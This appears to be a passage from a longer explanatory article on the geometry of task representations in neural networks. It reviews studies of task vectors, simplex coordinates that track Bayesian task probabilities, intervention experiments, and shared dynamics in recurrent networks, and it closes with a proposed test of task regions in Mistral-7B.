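An older experiment with LLaMA-7B found that the layers with the clearest clusters were not the most important ones. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave the model strings labelled 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. They reduced the hidden states at the labels to two principal components and measured the Mahalanobis distances between the clusters for different string lengths. The clusters were farthest apart in layer 2.

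The researchers then copied the hidden states at the labels into a prompt with random labels. This restored much of the model's accuracy and worked best in the middle layers. Removing information about string length from these states lowered accuracy in the early layers but barely affected it in the middle ones. A region drawn in layer 2 would have looked best but been a poor guide to where the model held the rule.

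The position of the token mattered too. Copying the hidden state from near the end of the prompt into a prompt without examples was enough for the model to name a country's capital. For the string-length rule, the same procedure left accuracy near chance because the information was spread over the labels. A latent code taken from the last token could miss such a task.

### Three tasks as the corners of a triangle

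In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the correct predictions. In one experiment, each task was a biased six-sided die. Each sequence consisted of rolls of one die, and the model had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of the next symbol given the current one. In a third, each task was a hidden set of weights for linear regression.

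The task vector for task $k$ is the average hidden state for that task minus the average over all tasks, computed late in the sequence, when the model has seen enough to identify the task:

$$\theta_k = \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \text{task } k] - \mu_t .$$

With three tasks, the vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane and form the corners of a triangle around the overall mean. The general name for this shape is a simplex, which has one corner per task. (Tasks that differ only by degree may lie along a curve instead.)

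Earlier in the sequence, the hidden state should lie somewhere between the corners. Yan and colleagues describe it as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current symbol. The coordinates $\beta_{t,k}$ are not negative and add up to 1. They are (1, 0, 0) at the first corner and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) at the center. To find them, the researchers subtract the mean from a hidden state, solve for the best-fitting coordinates that add up to 1, and adjust any negative ones.

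They then compared these coordinates with the probability of each task given the sequence so far. For the dice, Bayes' rule gives

$$\alpha_{t,k} = \frac{\prod_{i\le t} p_k(s_i)}{\sum_j \prod_{i\le t} p_j(s_i)},$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the chance that die $k$ lands on $s$. Suppose that die A lands on six half the time, while dice B and C do so a quarter of the time. After one six, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which puts the hidden state a quarter of the way from the center to A's corner. After two sixes, they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the state is halfway there.

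The measured coordinates followed the calculated probabilities closely in all three experiments. In the Markov-chain model, they accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the probabilities. They accounted for 16 percent when random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors.

A region fitted to long sequences from die A surrounds A's corner, so a short sequence from the same die falls outside it. A prompt can therefore fall outside the region for a familiar task because it is too short for the model to identify the task.

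### How much variance the task explains

The triangle is a useful description only if the task and the current symbol account for most of the variance in the hidden states. Yan and colleagues tested this by grouping the states by task and symbol and measuring the share of variance left within the groups. In the layers they report, that share at the end of the sequence was at most 2.5 percent for dice, 7.1 percent for Markov chains and 8.4 percent for regression.

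A second test checked whether the effects of task and symbol add up, by measuring how much of the variance between groups depended on particular combinations of the two. For dice, that share was at most 1.3 percent. For Markov chains, it was small in the early layers but reached 42 and 51 percent in the last two, where the hidden state increasingly encoded the prediction of the next symbol. The triangle also fitted the states less well in those two layers. The clearest task vectors came from the middle layers.

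Chaudhry uses the final layer. Averaging over tokens may reduce the influence of individual predictions, but the results from the small models are a reason to try a middle layer too.

### Moving a hidden state within the triangle

The coordinates might follow the probabilities without having any effect on the output. To test this, Yan and colleagues chose random points in the triangle and replaced the part of the hidden state that lay in its plane with each point in turn. They left the perpendicular part unchanged and let the model finish its computation. If the coordinates worked as probabilities, a point with coordinates (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) should produce a mixture of the three tasks' predictions in those proportions.

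The outputs moved toward the predicted mixtures. The average KL divergence between the outputs and the mixtures, which is zero for identical predictions, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

Further tests on the Markov-chain model checked whether the exact corners mattered or whether any change in the same plane would do.

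| Vectors used as corners | KL divergence after the move |
|---|---|
| Task vectors | 0.062 |
| Same plane, triangle rotated by 60 degrees | 0.112 |
| Same plane, two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| Same plane, all three corners relabelled | 0.198 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.223 |

The divergence was about 0.23 without any move. The points in the plane therefore had to correspond to the right tasks, so finding the right plane was not enough. Moving to the most probable task's corner instead of the mixture gave a divergence of 0.092, so the model also used the positions between the corners. This is much stronger evidence than a plot of three separate clusters, because each position implied a specific output and the model's output largely matched it.

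### Where a new task falls

Yan and colleagues trained the models on three major tasks, which supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which supplied the rest. They then tested the models on new tasks drawn at random from the same family, such as dice with biases that had not appeared in training.

Models trained with few minor tasks treated a new die as a mixture of the dice they had learned, while models trained with many relied on counts from the sequence itself, which work for any die. The models seem to have switched because each minor task supplied too little data to memorize when there were many. Wider models needed more minor tasks before they switched. When every minor task kept the same share of the training data, models trained with up to 256 minor tasks still relied on memorized tasks.

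The hidden states of new tasks also changed. At first, much of their variance lay in the plane of the major tasks, but in models trained with many minor tasks, they became nearly perpendicular to it.

The researchers then suppressed the two parts of the space separately. The first was the plane of the major tasks. For the second, they searched outside that plane for the directions whose suppression most harmed the minor tasks. This search used no data from the major tasks. The table shows the increase in loss as a percentage of the benefit the model normally gets from the preceding sequence, so 100 percent means the benefit is gone.

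| | Plane suppressed: major tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% | 2.9% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 1.9% |

Suppressing the plane damaged the major tasks and largely spared new ones, and suppressing the other directions did the reverse. Because each intervention harmed a different group, the results can't be explained by one group being easier to disrupt. The results from suppressing random directions also rule out a general effect of disturbing the hidden state.

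However, the researchers subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the relevant component, which reversed it instead of setting it to zero as an ordinary removal would. A reversed component can push the model toward the wrong task, which may explain the losses above 100 percent.

The search also required the second set of directions to be perpendicular to the plane, so this experiment can't show that the model would have arranged them that way without that requirement. A separate search in the Markov-chain model had no such requirement. From the third layer onward, the direction that mattered most for new tasks overlapped the plane no more than a random direction would. Early in training, the most important direction had overlapped the plane five to nine times as much as random directions, so the model learned this separation during training.

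A new task may barely show up in coordinates built from old tasks. Suppose that a new task's mean lies 10 units from the overall mean, but only 5 percent of the squared distance lies in the plane of the old tasks. In that plane, the new task appears just 2.2 units from the center, so a broad region around all the old tasks would include it. Tight regions around the corners would exclude it, but it would look much like a short prompt from a familiar task. Checking the reconstruction error could reveal the rest of the distance.

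Counts from the sequence still predicted 49 percent of the variance in the new tasks' coordinates in the plane, compared with 5 percent along random directions outside it. The coordinates seem to show which familiar tasks a new one resembles. This helps in choosing an adapter but could mislead someone trying to detect that the task is new.

A direction with little variance can be essential to the network. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to stop at a reward on a track. The network's sixth principal component accounted for only 4.1 percent of the variance, but holding it constant cut performance by 93 percent on trials where no cue marked the reward.

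### Twelve pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as finding antonyms or translating from English to French, with 20 examples in each prompt. For comparison, they made unnatural variants of each task, such as repeating the input word or spelling the answer backwards.

In 11 of the models, the space spanned by the natural tasks' vectors accounted for 51 to 67 percent of the variance in those tasks at the best layer, but 12 percent or less of the variance in the unnatural variants. The best layer was always near the middle of the network, such as layer 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B. In Gemma-3-4B, the exception, the space accounted for 38 percent of the variance even in ordinary prose, and only slightly more in the unnatural variants.

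The largest coordinate also identified the task from among five. Its accuracy was barely above chance after one example, at least 97 percent after four, and 100 percent after 20.

This part of the study is observational, because the researchers did not move any hidden states in the pretrained models. It also does not separate the task from surface features of the text, since backward spelling changes both. Ordinary prose with no task in it also scored close to zero in the other 11 models. A low score is therefore no evidence that a model has a separate mechanism for learning new tasks. A better comparison would pair familiar and unfamiliar rules that use the same words.

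In another experiment, the researchers varied the evidence more gradually by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of statements typical of one of three personalities. The coordinate for the matching personality started at one third and rose to about 0.95 after 128 statements. In lists that mixed two personalities, the coordinate followed the proportion of statements from each, with a correlation of 0.985. A hidden state's position between two regions evidently reflects the mix of statements, but it isn't known whether moving the state there would change the model's answers.

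### Where the triangle fails

The description failed for a language of brackets. Each task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, like a longer version of "(())()", and the researchers inserted random symbols between the brackets without changing their order. To predict the next bracket, the model had to keep track of the earlier ones.

The hidden state for a die settles near one point, because every new roll adds evidence about the same set of probabilities, but for the bracket strings it kept changing with the sequence of brackets so far. The number of open brackets explained only 16 to 42 percent of its variance, depending on the layer, while the whole sequence of earlier brackets explained 96 to 98 percent. Because the hidden state has no stable point for a bracket task, its average gives little information about the task, and an ellipsoid would mainly describe the model's position in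 the string.

A long memory doesn't always cause this failure. Yan and colleagues also tested Markov chains in which the next symbol depended on the last ten. Grouping the hidden states by task and current symbol left 90 percent of the variance unexplained at the end of the sequence, but grouping them by task and the last ten symbols left 8 percent. Widely scattered codes may therefore have a simple structure that the analyst missed by considering too little of the context.

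### Shared machinery in separate regions

Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a single hidden state from each step to the next. Neuroscientists train them on many short tasks, such as remembering a signal or choosing the weaker of two. The network usually receives a constant input that identifies the current task.

A simplified network shows how this input can create separate regions without separate computation. Let the hidden state be

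$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c_k ,$$

where $u_t$ is the sensory input and $c_k$ is the constant input for task $k$. If the network settles without sensory input, it settles at $x_k^* = (I-A)^{-1}c_k$. The deviation from that point, $y_t = x_t - x_k^*$, follows

$$y_{t+1} = A y_t + B u_t ,$$

which is the same for every task. With one coordinate, $A = 0.9$ and constant inputs of 0 and 1, the two tasks settle at 0 and 10. A brief signal of size 1 then fades through 0.9 and 0.81 in both. Their regions can be far apart, but the network stores the signal in the same way. Real networks are nonlinear, so the constant input can also change how they respond.

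Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that trained networks reuse such components. A motif is a pattern in how the hidden state changes over time, such as settling at a point that holds a memory. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) describes one of their results. One task required the network to wait before choosing the stronger of two signals, and another required it to choose the weaker. When a task required both waiting and choosing the weaker signal, the network combined the patterns from the two simpler tasks. It also did better on the combined task if it had already trained on more of the components. Guilhot and colleagues trace the finding that networks learn tasks in parts to an earlier study by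 Yang and colleagues (2019) as well.

Guilhot and colleagues used this result to test three ways of comparing networks. They trained networks on none, some or all of the components and checked which method recovered the expected order of similarity to a network trained on the combined task. Only the method that compared the rules by which the hidden states changed recovered that order. The other two compared the shapes traced by the hidden states. A task region contains even less information than those shapes, since it includes only positions, not the order in which the network visits them.

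Different behaviour can also come from overlapping activity. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyzed 20 recurrent networks trained on five kinds of choice. While the networks received the cue for the current task, four of the tasks used largely the same directions of the space, although the choices differed and one involved three options instead of two. The fifth task presented its options one after the other and used nearly perpendicular directions, apparently because the network had to remember the first option. These results show that a network needn't give each task its own set of directions. They don't prove that the tasks' regions would overlap, because two tasks can use the same directions and still occupy different positions.

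The regions of the two Gaussian tasks whose means were 4 standard deviations apart overlap heavily, but an output that depends only on position along the line through the means could still give opposite answers for the two tasks with few errors.

Brains also seem to share directions of neural activity across tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same directions carried information in more than one of them (*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*).

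### A convincing test

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Mistral-7B handles code separately from other instructions. The prompts should come in pairs that match in topic, length and format, such as a request to explain how to sort a list of names and a request for a program that sorts it. The wording should vary so that no single word identifies the task. The analyst would fit the regions on some topics and wordings and test them on others.

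If the regions remain separate, the next step is to move hidden states between them. The analyst could replace the part of an instruction prompt's hidden state that lies along the task directions with the corresponding part from a code prompt. If those directions control the task, the model should become more likely to write code about the original topic. Equally large moves along random directions should have much less effect. The moved states also need to stay within the range that the network normally produces, since an extreme state can disrupt the output whatever information it contains.

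Even a successful move would not show that the two tasks use separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism could respond to both positions. To show that they do, the analyst would need to find one set of directions whose removal harms only performance on code and another whose removal harms only performance on other instructions.

Chaudhry's system allows a simple version of the test because the coordinates select the adapters. The run with a fixed random list of coordinates doesn't show whether the two regions have different roles. It would be more informative to process each held-out code prompt with the coordinates of an instruction prompt. If perplexity on code stayed near 4.62, code would not need its own region. If perplexity rose much more than it did after random moves of the same size, the position of the code prompts would matter, at least in a system trained to put them there.
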